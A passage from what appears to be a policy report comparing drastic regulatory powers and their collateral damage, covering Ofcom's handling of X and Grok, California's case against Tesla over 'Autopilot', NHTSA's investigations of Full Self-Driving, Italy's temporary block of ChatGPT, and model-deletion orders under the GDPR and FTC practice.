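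### Why xAI's own chatbot was out of reach

Ofcom investigated X but not xAI, which also offers Grok as a separate service. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that the law covers three kinds of service: those on which users share content with one another, search services, and those that publish pornography. A chatbot falls outside all three if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography.

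Much of what a chatbot produces falls outside the rules, even when the chatbot itself is covered. An image it makes without searching the internet is generally covered only if users can share it with each other on the service or if it is pornographic, in which case the provider must check users' ages. A photograph that Grok altered to undress someone was therefore within Ofcom's remit if Grok posted it on X, but generally not if it was made in the standalone service. Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there. It was still considering whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks, and Britain's data protection regulator opened its own investigation into X and xAI.

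This gap also weakened the case for blocking X. A block would have cut off millions of people who had never used the image tool, while someone determined to make such images could have tried the separate service. In the earlier formula, C would have been just as large and H smaller than it first appeared, although a block would still have stopped the images from spreading on X. The government wanted powers to bring chatbots clearly within the law, according to a *Financial Times* report quoted by CREATe, a research centre.

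### What Ofcom asked Parliament for

Ofcom gave its fullest account of these limits in *Online Safety Act – evidence session follow-up* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter dated 6 October 2026 to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which was examining how well the law worked. The notice for the hearing that led to the letter mentions criticism of Ofcom as "slow" and "reactive" (Communications and Digital Committee, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026). In the letter, Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety group, answered a question about how Parliament could strengthen business disruption measures. He does not mention X or Grok, but several of his points apply directly to the case.

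Griffiths wrote that the interim test helps less than its wording suggests, because showing that a provider is "likely" to be failing would in practice take about as much evidence as a full order. Ofcom therefore suggested a lower threshold, under which it could apply to the court once it had grounds to suspect a breach, if the matter was urgent and risked serious harm to the public interest. The complaint about the interim test is plausible, since a court asked to disrupt a service with millions of users would probably want strong evidence whatever the statute said. But a regulator asking for new powers has an interest in stressing the weakness of its existing ones, and a judge might accept less evidence than Ofcom expects.

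Griffiths also pointed out that even with a lower threshold, the process would remain "court-led" and not particularly fast. He raised the possibility of letting Ofcom require providers to take interim action in urgent cases, subject to limits and safeguards that the letter does not specify.

That power was missing in January, when Ofcom could not, within days, order X to switch off one feature while the investigation continued. Britain has other steps between a warning and a block, including fines and the order that cuts off payments and advertising. Ofcom can also order a company to take specific steps, but only at the end of an investigation, and after almost eleven months this one has not reached the provisional stage. Interim orders are quicker, but they bind banks, advertisers and internet providers, which cannot fix Grok. X's own changes on 14 January are good evidence that a narrow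 restriction was technically possible without shutting down the rest of the site.

An urgent order might also make the threat of a block more credible. Ofcom has to show that X failed in broad duties to assess risks and take proportionate steps, which leaves much to dispute. Showing that X had ignored an instruction to disable one tool by a certain date would be much simpler. If Parliament made such an instruction enforceable through the existing orders, defying it would itself be a continuing breach. But X could challenge the instruction in court, and Ofcom would still need enough evidence to know what to order. Cheshire told MPs that Ofcom did not know what Grok had actually done "until we got into the investigation".

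Several of the letter's other proposals deal with companies that avoid enforcement. Ofcom wants to be able to seek an order against a service that has stopped breaking the rules, perhaps by blocking British visitors or taking its site down, but could easily start again. It also wants "dynamic" orders that would cover copies of a blocked site without a new application. If Parliament dropped the requirement of a continuing breach altogether, a company in X's position could no longer defeat an application by changing the offending feature. The company would also have less reason to change the feature quickly, because doing so would no longer remove the threat of an order.

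Griffiths's figures show how weak fines, a less drastic power, can be. Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2 percent of the amount. Most of the targets were small services based overseas, and some had arranged their corporate structures to avoid enforcement. Under the statute, Ofcom can obtain a business disruption order over an unpaid fine only if the original breach is also continuing.

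These figures are weaker evidence about X, because Griffiths expected larger companies to be more likely to pay and to have British assets that Ofcom could pursue. For such a company, a fine of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue is a serious threat that has little effect on users. But in the Grok case, Ofcom could impose a fine only after the investigation, long after most of the images had been made and shared.

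### The European Commission's case and the blocks in Asia

The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the case mainly concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its site, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report beforehand. The Commission also said it might impose interim measures if X did not make meaningful changes.

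Article 70 of the Digital Services Act gives the European Commission a power that is, on paper, close to the one Ofcom wants. The Commission can order interim measures against a very large platform when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to users and a prima facie case that the platform has broken the law. It doesn't have to apply to a court first, and it can address the order to the platform itself.

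There is no public sign that the Commission has used this power against X over Grok. Vergnolle, writing on 3 December 2026, treats the investigation as undecided. X had changed the tool twelve days before the case opened, which made it harder to argue that the danger was urgent. The Commission's experience suggests that a new power may not solve Ofcom's problem, because an authority with an intermediate measure may still act too late to need it, or choose not to use it.

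Vergnolle's evidence suggests that the Commission could have had a strong case on risk assessment. X has published three annual risk reports under the law, and none assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. But an interim order responds to urgent damage, and an omission from a report is easier to punish with a fine at the end of the case.

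The Commission has used interim measures against a large American company in a competition case, which involved a different legal test. It ordered Meta to restore other companies' AI assistants to WhatsApp on the earlier terms for up to three years while it investigates, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The order gave users more services to choose from, so the Commission had little collateral damage to fear.

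Indonesia and Malaysia acted more bluntly and temporarily blocked Grok, though neither blocked X as a whole. Blocking a chatbot disrupts far fewer people than blocking a social network that many use for news, and a government can reverse the block when the company offers changes. The two countries showed that a temporary block was practical for some governments. Their example is weaker evidence about what Ofcom should have done, because British law gave the regulator no power over most of the standalone chatbot's images and required it to convince a court before blocking anything.

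### Why Ofcom held back

Ofcom said publicly that it was concerned about the side effects of blocking. In a note to its announcement of 12 January, it called blocking "a significant regulatory intervention" because it affects the services and information available to people in Britain. In its February update, it said it was unlikely to seek blocks routinely, "given the impact it could have on freedom of expression in the UK".

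They are also general statements about the power. Ofcom never said that it had considered blocking X and decided against it to protect X's users. In January it said that it would "not hesitate" to use the power where appropriate and proportionate, and that it had already warned the provider of a suicide forum that it was prepared to go to court. Such a forum has far fewer ordinary users to protect than X, which fits the view that Ofcom weighs collateral damage. But Cheshire later mentioned the forum as a case in which Ofcom had run into the limits of the law, so a small audience did not make enforcement easy.

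Kendall told Parliament that 19 million people in Britain were on X and that more than a quarter of them used it as their main source of news, which gives some indication of how many people a block might have affected. She was explaining why the government should keep posting there, and did not argue against a block. In the same speech she promised to back Ofcom if it used its full powers. Ministers could not have ordered a block themselves, and in April a junior minister told MPs that enforcement decisions were "a matter for Ofcom alone", according to Parallel Parliament's *Grok* (2026).

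Officials spoke at least as often about legal risk. On 27 January, Ofcom told an audience in Edinburgh that a block remained possible but its case would have to meet a high standard to avoid court challenges, according to *Grok ban remains on table* (Figueiredo, 2026). Cheshire told MPs in October that Ofcom would not take "stupid risk profiles on key legal cases". He added that the agency was facing 50 lawyers from Meta, TikTok and X in court that week.

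The United States gave Ofcom another reason for caution. The Washington Examiner's *US issues stark warning to UK over potential ban of Musk's X* reported that Sarah Rogers, a State Department official, said "nothing is off the table" if Britain banned X. The options reportedly included barring British officials from travelling to the United States. Eastern Eye, drawing on *The Telegraph*, described plans to question or subpoena Ofcom staff who went there. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman, said she was drafting sanctions legislation, according to City AM's *Trump official warns UK on 'Russia-style' X ban after Grok row*.

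These threats could have frightened the decision-makers, but no British official has said they did. According to MLex, Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that the agency is not required to consider how its work affects trade deals with the United States and is "very open" to risk in enforcement. Trade concerns could still have influenced the decision without such a requirement, but the claim that American pressure stopped a block is an inference from motive and timing.

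The European Commission's experience suggests that such pressure does not always work, and that milder penalties attract it too. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in a separate case, over blue checkmarks it considered deceptive. The fine was the first under the Digital Services Act and followed a two-year investigation. The Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). In September, the US Department of Justice announced in *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) that the American government was asking to join the case on X's side. According to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026), the Commission replied that it was ready to defend the fine in court. Vergnolle nonetheless describes European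 regulators as under "intense pressure" from Washington and sees the Grok investigation as a test of whether they will enforce the law.

Some critics think Ofcom is too timid. Sir Jeremy Wright, who helped to design the legislation as a minister, told peers in November that it "allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take". His remarks appear in the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026). Lorna Woods, a law professor whose work shaped the law, suggested at the same hearing that Ofcom had concentrated on the duties spelled out in the text and was perhaps "at sea" with the rest. The former MP Damian Collins thought Ofcom was reading its powers too narrowly, and said in particular that platforms must not wait for complaints before looking for illegal content. All three were talking about the whole law, in answer to a question about children's exposure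 to harmful material. If they are right, Ofcom's caution extends well beyond cases in which a block would hurt millions of users, so fear of collateral damage can explain only part of it.

From 15 January, the legal threshold alone is enough to explain why Ofcom did not block X. Ofcom would have had to prove a continuing breach serious enough to justify cutting off the whole site, when X had already restricted the tool. Concern for users and fear of the United States may also have made Ofcom more comfortable with not blocking the site.

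The period from 5 to 14 January is harder to interpret. The harm was plain, and Ofcom could have applied for an interim order without finishing an investigation. But it would have had only a few days to gather evidence for a blunt remedy against one of the country's main sources of news. Concern for users cannot be fully separated from legal caution, because Ofcom knew the court would have to weigh those users' rights. Only Ofcom's internal advice from those ten days could show whether it considered an interim order and why it did not seek one.

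## California and Tesla: suspending a carmaker's licences

In December 2025 the California DMV ruled that Tesla had misled buyers by calling its driver-assistance features "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". A judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to build and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV instead gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot". Tesla dropped the name, and no suspension took effect. The DMV had already proved its case when it set the deadline, whereas Ofcom had talked about blocking X when its investigation was just beginning.

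### The dispute over the names

Both features can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. From May 2021, Tesla's website described a system designed to make short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The department said the cars could not do this when Tesla published the claim and still could not.

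The department brought separate cases against Tesla's dealer and manufacturing licences. California DMV's *Accusation* (2022), which opened the dealer case, is stamped July 2022. The department's later announcements date the accusations to November 2023, which may refer to revised versions.

Judge Juliet Cox of the state's Office of Administrative Hearings heard the cases over five days in July 2025. Tesla's lawyer argued that the company had "clearly and consistently" told buyers that the cars needed supervision, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). But Cox found that the naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", as quoted by the electric-car news site Electrek (2026). On 20 November she proposed suspending both licences for 30 days.

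State law gave the department the final decision. On 16 December it accepted Cox's findings but reduced the penalties. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension, so it would never take effect. Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", but the dealer suspension would follow after 60 days if the company had not dealt with its use of the word "Autopilot". (Bloomberg's *Tesla Faces California Sales Halt Over Marketing of Autopilot* (2025) gave the period as 90 days, to allow for an appeal or compliance, but the department's announcement gave it as 60.)

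The department announced on 17 February 2026 that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) says Tesla avoided the suspension of both licences by doing so, but the department had already dropped the manufacturing suspension unconditionally.

Tesla had changed more than the name. Electrek reported that in January the company ended Autopilot as a product in the United States and Canada and moved Full Self-Driving to a subscription. Tesla obeyed the order but challenged the finding behind it in court. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla accused the department of "wrongfully and baselessly" labelling it a false advertiser, in a complaint dated 13 February, a day before the 60 days ran out.

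### What a suspension would have stopped

Tesla sells its cars directly to the public, so if it had lost its dealer licence for a month, no independent dealers could have kept selling new ones. Most buyers could have waited or bought another make. Sales staff might have lost income, but Tesla would have borne most of the loss, which would have been large. C, the cost to the public, would have been fairly small.

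The manufacturing suspension would have done more harm to third parties. It would have covered Tesla's plant in Fremont, according to Automotive Report's *California threatens Tesla with 30-day suspension of sales license*. Thousands of people work there, and almost none of them could have had a role in the wording on Tesla's website. Suppliers would have lost orders, and buyers outside California might have had to wait for their cars.

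Neither suspension would have taken any Teslas off the road or disabled any features, so existing owners could have kept using Autopilot. The suspensions would have been drastic for Tesla's business, but they would have made the roads safer only indirectly, by forcing the company to describe its cars more accurately to new buyers.

### Why the department held back

The department's director, Steve Gordon, called the delay "one more chance" for Tesla to put things right, Insurance Journal reported. In the department's announcement, he said Tesla could take "simple steps" to resolve the matter permanently, as other carmakers had done. Mui and Nieves (2025) wrote in *California DMV gives Tesla more time after judge calls for suspending sales* that the department had spared Tesla in the hope that it would correct its claims.

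None of these statements mentions workers, customers or the state's economy. The news report *Tesla misled customers about self-driving features, judge rules* says that the department avoided "a costly shutdown" at a difficult time for electric-car makers, but this is the reporter's description of the effect, not a reason the department gave. The claim that the department acted to prevent collateral damage is therefore an inference.

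The inference is stronger for the factory than for sales. A wish to give Tesla another chance explains why the department delayed the dealer suspension, but not why it dropped the manufacturing suspension for good, since it could have made both depend on the same deadline. Stopping the factory would have hurt more outsiders than stopping sales. But the offence had little to do with manufacturing, and officials may have dropped the suspension because they thought closing a factory was the wrong punishment for misleading advertising, or because they worried that a court would think so.

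### The immediate suspension of Cruise

Two years earlier, the same department had stopped another company's cars without giving it a deadline. In October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her as it tried to pull over. Later that month the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. It said the cars were not safe for the public and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, in part by not showing officials the footage of the dragging at first. Cruise denied withholding the footage.

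Stopping the service did the public little harm, though Cruise's employees had much more to lose. Cruise had at most a few hundred driverless cars in the city, and its passengers could take a taxi, a bus or a ride with a human driver. Cruise owned the cars, so nobody lost the use of a vehicle they had paid for. The company could keep testing with a safety driver at the wheel.

The department had also tried a milder step before the suspension. In August 2023, after earlier crashes, it asked Cruise to halve the number of driverless cars it was operating, and Cruise agreed. The department later imposed the suspension because of a new crash and a dispute over evidence, not because Cruise had refused to obey the earlier request.

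Collateral damage does not explain the whole difference between the two cases. Cruise's cars posed a direct physical danger, and suspending the permits removed it at once. The procedures also differed. The department could suspend a driverless permit before any dispute over the suspension was resolved. To discipline the holder of an ordinary licence, it often needs approval from an administrative law judge, according to Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*, which describes drastic action against manufacturers as rare.

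That faster power did not cover Teslas driven by their owners, because the permits are for cars that drive themselves. These cars do not, which is also how the department proved that Tesla's advertising was false.

### What a recall does

The power to regulate how Teslas drive belongs mainly to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Its best-known tool is the recall, which requires the manufacturer to tell owners about a safety defect and fix it for free. Owners can usually keep driving until then. In August 2026, for instance, Tesla recalled more than 20,000 cars because their headlights were too bright, though it had not yet worked out how to fix them, according to TechRadar's *'Currently under development'*.

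A recall by software update is less disruptive still, because the manufacturer can repair the car over the internet, without a garage visit. Tesla recalled two million cars this way in December 2023. The update added warnings and checks meant to keep drivers attentive while they used Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. Owners kept the feature.

NHTSA therefore has little collateral damage to fear from such a recall. But writing and sending an update costs a manufacturer far less than rebuilding two million cars, so the prospect of this kind of recall may not persuade a company to be more careful beforehand. An update can also fail to solve the problem. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the Autopilot update was adequate, after further crashes in cars that had received it.

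### The investigations of Full Self-Driving

NHTSA has since turned to Full Self-Driving. Its most advanced investigation concerns how the system performs when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone, with software that is supposed to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes. By March 2026 it had identified nine, one of them fatal (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). In the crashes it reviewed, the system either failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the impact.

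Tesla began work on an improved warning system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla's own assessment was that the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine cases. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had sent out the update or which cars had it. The agency also believed gaps in Tesla's data could have led the company to underreport crashes.

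In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically comes before a recall. It now covers about 3.2 million cars, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. On 2 July the agency sent Tesla 24 sets of questions, with answers due by 12 August. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us" and why a 2024 update changed the poor-visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. For each change Tesla has made to the system, it must say whether it intends to file a recall and, if not, why. If Tesla doesn't answer fully, it could be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation, to a maximum of about $139 million.

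In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into cars that ran red lights or broke other traffic laws while Full Self-Driving was on. The agency's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) estimated that the investigation covered about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA asked Tesla for information that December. There is no public sign that the case has gone beyond the preliminary stage, or that either investigation had led to a recall by early December 2026.

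More people have died in Tesla crashes in the meantime. On 22 August 2026 a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed the driver of an oncoming car. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control, but *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla marked its driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged" in its report to NHTSA. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further cases in November. These reports do not show that the software caused the crashes, because manufacturers must report a fatal crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The public versions also leave out so much that readers cannot tell whether a driver was using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving.

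Fear of disruptive side effects does not explain NHTSA's slow pace well. The most likely remedy is another software update, which would inconvenience almost no one, yet the visibility investigation has lasted more than two years. The agency's questions suggest that it still lacks evidence, much of which Tesla holds.

Switching off Full Self-Driving altogether, by contrast, would take away a feature that Tesla has advertised at $99 a month and says makes driving safer. If Tesla is right about safety, a shutdown could cause some crashes while preventing others, and NHTSA would have to compare the two. NHTSA has not publicly given the risk of causing crashes as a reason for delay.

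The agency would face a much easier choice over Tesla's driverless cars. In September 2026 it began examining how Tesla had certified the Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel or pedals. In October it began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. It estimated that each case involved about 1,000 vehicles. With so few cars, as with Cruise's in 2023, a halt would inconvenience a limited number of passengers.

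### Whether the deadline worked

California's threat achieved its aim. Tesla had kept using the word "Autopilot" for more than three years after the department first accused it, but dropped it within two months of the decision. Tesla had good reason to believe that it would otherwise be suspended, because a judge had already ruled against it, the department had adopted the ruling, and the penalty could take effect without anyone winning another case. Carrying out the threat would have done the public little harm, and Tesla only had to change some words to avoid a month without sales in the country's most populous state.

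This resembles the earlier example in which a delayed ban became believable, but here the delay only gave Tesla time to comply. Its existing customers did not need time to find a substitute, because a sales suspension would not have affected their cars. The department also dropped the factory suspension, which reduced the damage it would do if it had to act and probably made the remaining threat more convincing.

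Tesla may also have had other motives. Ending Autopilot as a product gave customers a reason to pay for Full Self-Driving instead, and Electrek called the change "convenient" for the company. Tesla had also added "(Supervised)" to the Full Self-Driving name before the department set any deadline. The timing suggests that the threat of suspension mattered, but Tesla might have dropped the Autopilot name anyway.

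The threat also came late. Nearly five years passed between the advertising the department objected to and its announcement that Tesla had complied. Tesla sold cars under the disputed names for most of that time, and the department announced no fine. Another company might conclude that it can keep a profitable but misleading name until a judge rules against it, then drop it without paying a fine. Private lawsuits could make that more expensive, but in October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had allowed Tesla's California customers to bring class actions over its self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026).

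California's order did not change how the cars drive, but it might have made the roads slightly safer, since a driver who expects a car to drive itself is less likely to watch the road. NHTSA raised a similar concern in its July letter, writing that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system was struggling or that they were responsible for stepping in.

But Tesla has also made claims about the system that don't depend on the word "Autopilot". In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each implies that the system can do more than it can. On its website, Tesla used the line "Drives for You", with a footnote about supervision. On X, it wrote that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions". When a user asked whether it was all right to text while driving, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding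 traffic, yes". NHTSA did not date the statements, and some are probably older than California's decision. Tesla could repeat all of them and still comply with the department's deadline. To stop such claims, California would probably have to begin a new case, and the last one took more than three years to produce a threat that Tesla took seriously.

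## Data protection orders: blocking ChatGPT and deleting models

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, moved against ChatGPT far faster than California did against Tesla. On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, and on 30 March the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI switched the service off there and restored it four weeks later, after making changes the authority had demanded. Authorities can go further and order a company to delete a trained model, but none is publicly known to have done so for a widely used model.

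### The block and its nine conditions

The bug had also exposed names, e-mail addresses and parts of some subscribers' card details. It may have affected 440 people in Italy, according to the Garante's later decision on the case, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). The authority was more worried about how OpenAI ran ChatGPT in general. OpenAI had not properly told people that it used their data to train its models, and the authority saw no legal basis for this use. OpenAI also did not check users' ages, although the service was meant for people over 13. In addition, ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.

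The authority used its power under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, to temporarily limit a company's data processing. A chatbot cannot answer users without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reported.

OpenAI offered to meet the authority on 3 April, and on 11 April the authority set nine conditions. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) required OpenAI to meet the first seven by 30 April:

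- publish an explanation of how it used personal data for training;
- show users that explanation before they registered;
- let people who had never used ChatGPT object to the use of their data;
- let users object to training on their conversations;
- let people have false information about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, deleted;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
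- ask users in Italy their age when they returned.

The authority would lift the block once OpenAI had done these things. The other two conditions, a plan for verifying ages and an information campaign in the Italian media, had separate deadlines. ChatGPT was back on 28 April, and ANSA (2023), the Italian news agency, quoted the authority's account of the improvements. OpenAI was still studying how to correct false statements about people, and in the meantime gave those affected a form for their requests.

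When the authority imposed the block, it also had a narrower power under the GDPR to order a company to comply by a deadline, which it used on 11 April. It therefore started near the top of the enforcement pyramid and worked down. This got quick results, with OpenAI offering a meeting within four days and making most of the changes within a month. A company with no recognised European office might have responded much more slowly to a letter.

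The order of 11 April does not mention the block's effect on people who used ChatGPT for work, though Fortune (2023) reported that the authority said it did not want to hamper AI's development. Jeremy Bertomeu, an accounting professor who studied the ban, complained that the authority had acted "without any consultation of affected parties or elected officials". *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023) also reports his view that regulators should weigh costs and benefits before acting.

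Despite such criticism, at the start of 2025 the authority restricted DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that had gained millions of downloads within days, according to the Garante (2026). ChatGPT and DeepSeek were both new when the authority acted, so few people can have come to depend on them.

### What a month without ChatGPT did to work

ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, about 3 percent of the population. The block began suddenly and did not apply in neighbouring countries, so economists could use it as a natural experiment. They compared the change in Italy with the change elsewhere over the same period:

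effect = (Italy during the ban − Italy before) − (other countries during the ban − other countries before)

The subtraction removes anything that affected all the countries alike, such as Easter.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The Italian users' output fell by about 50 percent in the first two working days of the ChatGPT block and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools to get around internet blocks.

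*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced the earlier paper and dropped that figure. It studied over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days on either side of the ban. It found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, though they did slightly less routine work such as debugging. Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to record some work on each of the first two working days without ChatGPT, perhaps because they had been losing time on its wrong answers.

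Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) thought a few days was too short to judge the ban's effects, so in *Beyond Code* they followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and four weeks afterwards. Productivity, measured by new projects, saved changes and proposed changes to shared code, fell by 6.4 percent during the ban and then returned to its earlier level. Programmers' use of new languages fell by 8.4 percent. Beginners gained the most productivity from having ChatGPT, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky had found. The disagreement about beginners is unresolved because the studies used different periods, measures and comparison countries.

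Both studies measured the loss of one service when others were available. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy. Programmers could also reach ChatGPT by hiding their location, and they are better placed than most people to get around a block.

The ban also affected financial analysts. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, found that analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. An earlier working paper by the same team, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that shares in the Italian firms most exposed to generative AI did about 9 percent worse during the ban than shares in less exposed ones. One month's disruption can hardly explain such a large gap. If a company is worth 15 times its yearly profit, losing a month's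 profit would lower its value by less than 1 percent. Investors may have feared a much longer ban or stricter regulation, or the exposed firms may have had other troubles.

The block seems to have done modest and mostly temporary harm. A similar block would probably do more harm now, because many more firms have built their work around chatbots and the models behind them.

### The fine and the court in Rome

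OpenAI met the seven urgent conditions, but the authority considered that it had not met the separate requirement to run an information campaign. OpenAI had placed notices in two newspapers and given an interview to one of them without first agreeing the content with the authority. The authority had reserved the right to intervene urgently again, but it did not block ChatGPT a second time, which would have been hard to justify over the information campaign.

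In November 2024, the Italian authority instead fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6 percent of the company's worldwide revenue in 2023. Of this, €5.68 million was for the failed campaign, €9 million for the problems with training, transparency and age checks, and €320,000 for not reporting the data leak to the authority. The authority also ordered a new six-month campaign.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026) heard OpenAI's appeal and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European office leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary six days before the block, and the Irish authority recognised it as OpenAI's European establishment in February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date, but the court held that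 the Garante should have passed the unfinished case to Ireland.

The court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) expects the Irish authority to take up that question. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". It doubts that the fine was proportionate but thinks the breaches are hard to contest.

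The block on ChatGPT was the more drastic power, and it worked within a month. The fine took 19 months to impose and then failed in court. It failed because OpenAI's legal home had changed, so the case does not show that fines are weak in general. That change also limits blocks, because Ireland's regulator now leads on OpenAI and the Garante could generally block ChatGPT on its own only as an urgent, provisional measure.

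### Why deleting a model is drastic

OpenAI could restore ChatGPT in Italy as soon as the authority allowed it. A deleted model is gone unless the company trains it again.

Nobody can delete one person's data from a trained language model as they would delete a file, even though the model may be able to reproduce that person's details. The model consists of billions of numbers, which training adjusts repeatedly so that the model predicts the training text better. Each document slightly changes many of these numbers, and each number reflects very many documents.

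A developer can filter the model's answers, which hides the data but leaves it in the model. The developer can also train the model further to suppress the data, a technique called unlearning, but it may be hard to prove that the data is gone. The most reliable method is to train a new model without the data, which can take months and cost about as much as training the first one.

If the developer can't or won't do any of this, an authority can order it to delete the model. American lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, because the company gives up what it gained from the unlawful data. If one document in a thousand was unlawful, the order also destroys what the model learned from the other 999, along with any specialised versions the company made from the model. Customers who built products on the model have to replace it or close those products. If the company had published the model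 for download, copies would survive, so the order would hurt the company's customers without fully ending the harm.

### What European authorities may order

The Irish authority asked for guidance on these questions in September 2024, just after a dispute with X over Grok. It had taken X to court for training the chatbot on European users' posts, and X had agreed to permanently stop training Grok on posts from a period of about three months. The agreement left Grok running.

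The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the EU's national authorities, replied that December with Opinion 28/2024. The EDPB (2024) lists measures an authority may take when a developer has trained a model on unlawfully processed data. The authority may fine the developer, temporarily limit the processing or order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that part cannot be erased, the authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both.

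An authority must choose a measure that is appropriate, necessary and proportionate. The opinion suggests considering the risk to the people whose data the developer used, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. An authority may also consider whether the developer could fix the problem another way, such as by retraining the model. An authority could therefore give the developer time to train a replacement and order the old model deleted only when that time was up, so that customers always had a model to use.

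The list doesn't include harm to the model's users, but it is open, so an authority may consider such harm but doesn't have to. The American law on medical devices and the British law on blocking websites are stricter, since both require someone to consider the people who rely on the device or website.

How far an order reaches depends on who runs the model and whether it still contains personal data:

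| Situation | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|
| The developer runs the model, which still contains personal data | It may make the later use unlawful too, depending on the case |
| Another company runs the model, which still contains personal data | The authority examines both companies, and asks whether the second checked how the first had trained the model |
| The developer has made the model anonymous | It should not affect the later use, if the developer can demonstrate that the model is anonymous |

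Collateral damage is most likely in the second situation. A hospital or accounting firm that had nothing to do with the training could find its own use of the model in doubt, especially after a court or authority had ruled against the developer. Under the opinion, such organizations should look into a model's origins before they use it, in more detail when the risk is higher, but a small firm has little chance of finding out what data a large developer trained on.

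In the third situation, where the model is anonymous, the developer has a strong defence against a deletion order, because using the model no longer affects anyone's personal data. Authorities may still punish the original breach.

### The American deletion orders

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further than the European authorities by ordering companies to delete models. In its best-known cases, though, the public lost very little when the models were deleted.

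Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app that about 12 million people had installed. The FTC accused it of using millions of faces from users' photos to develop face recognition without properly telling them. In a settlement announced in January 2021, Everalbum agreed to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with those photos. But it had already closed the app the previous August. The company, by then renamed Paravision, also said it had already released a newer model that used none of those photos, so its face recognition customers had a replacement.

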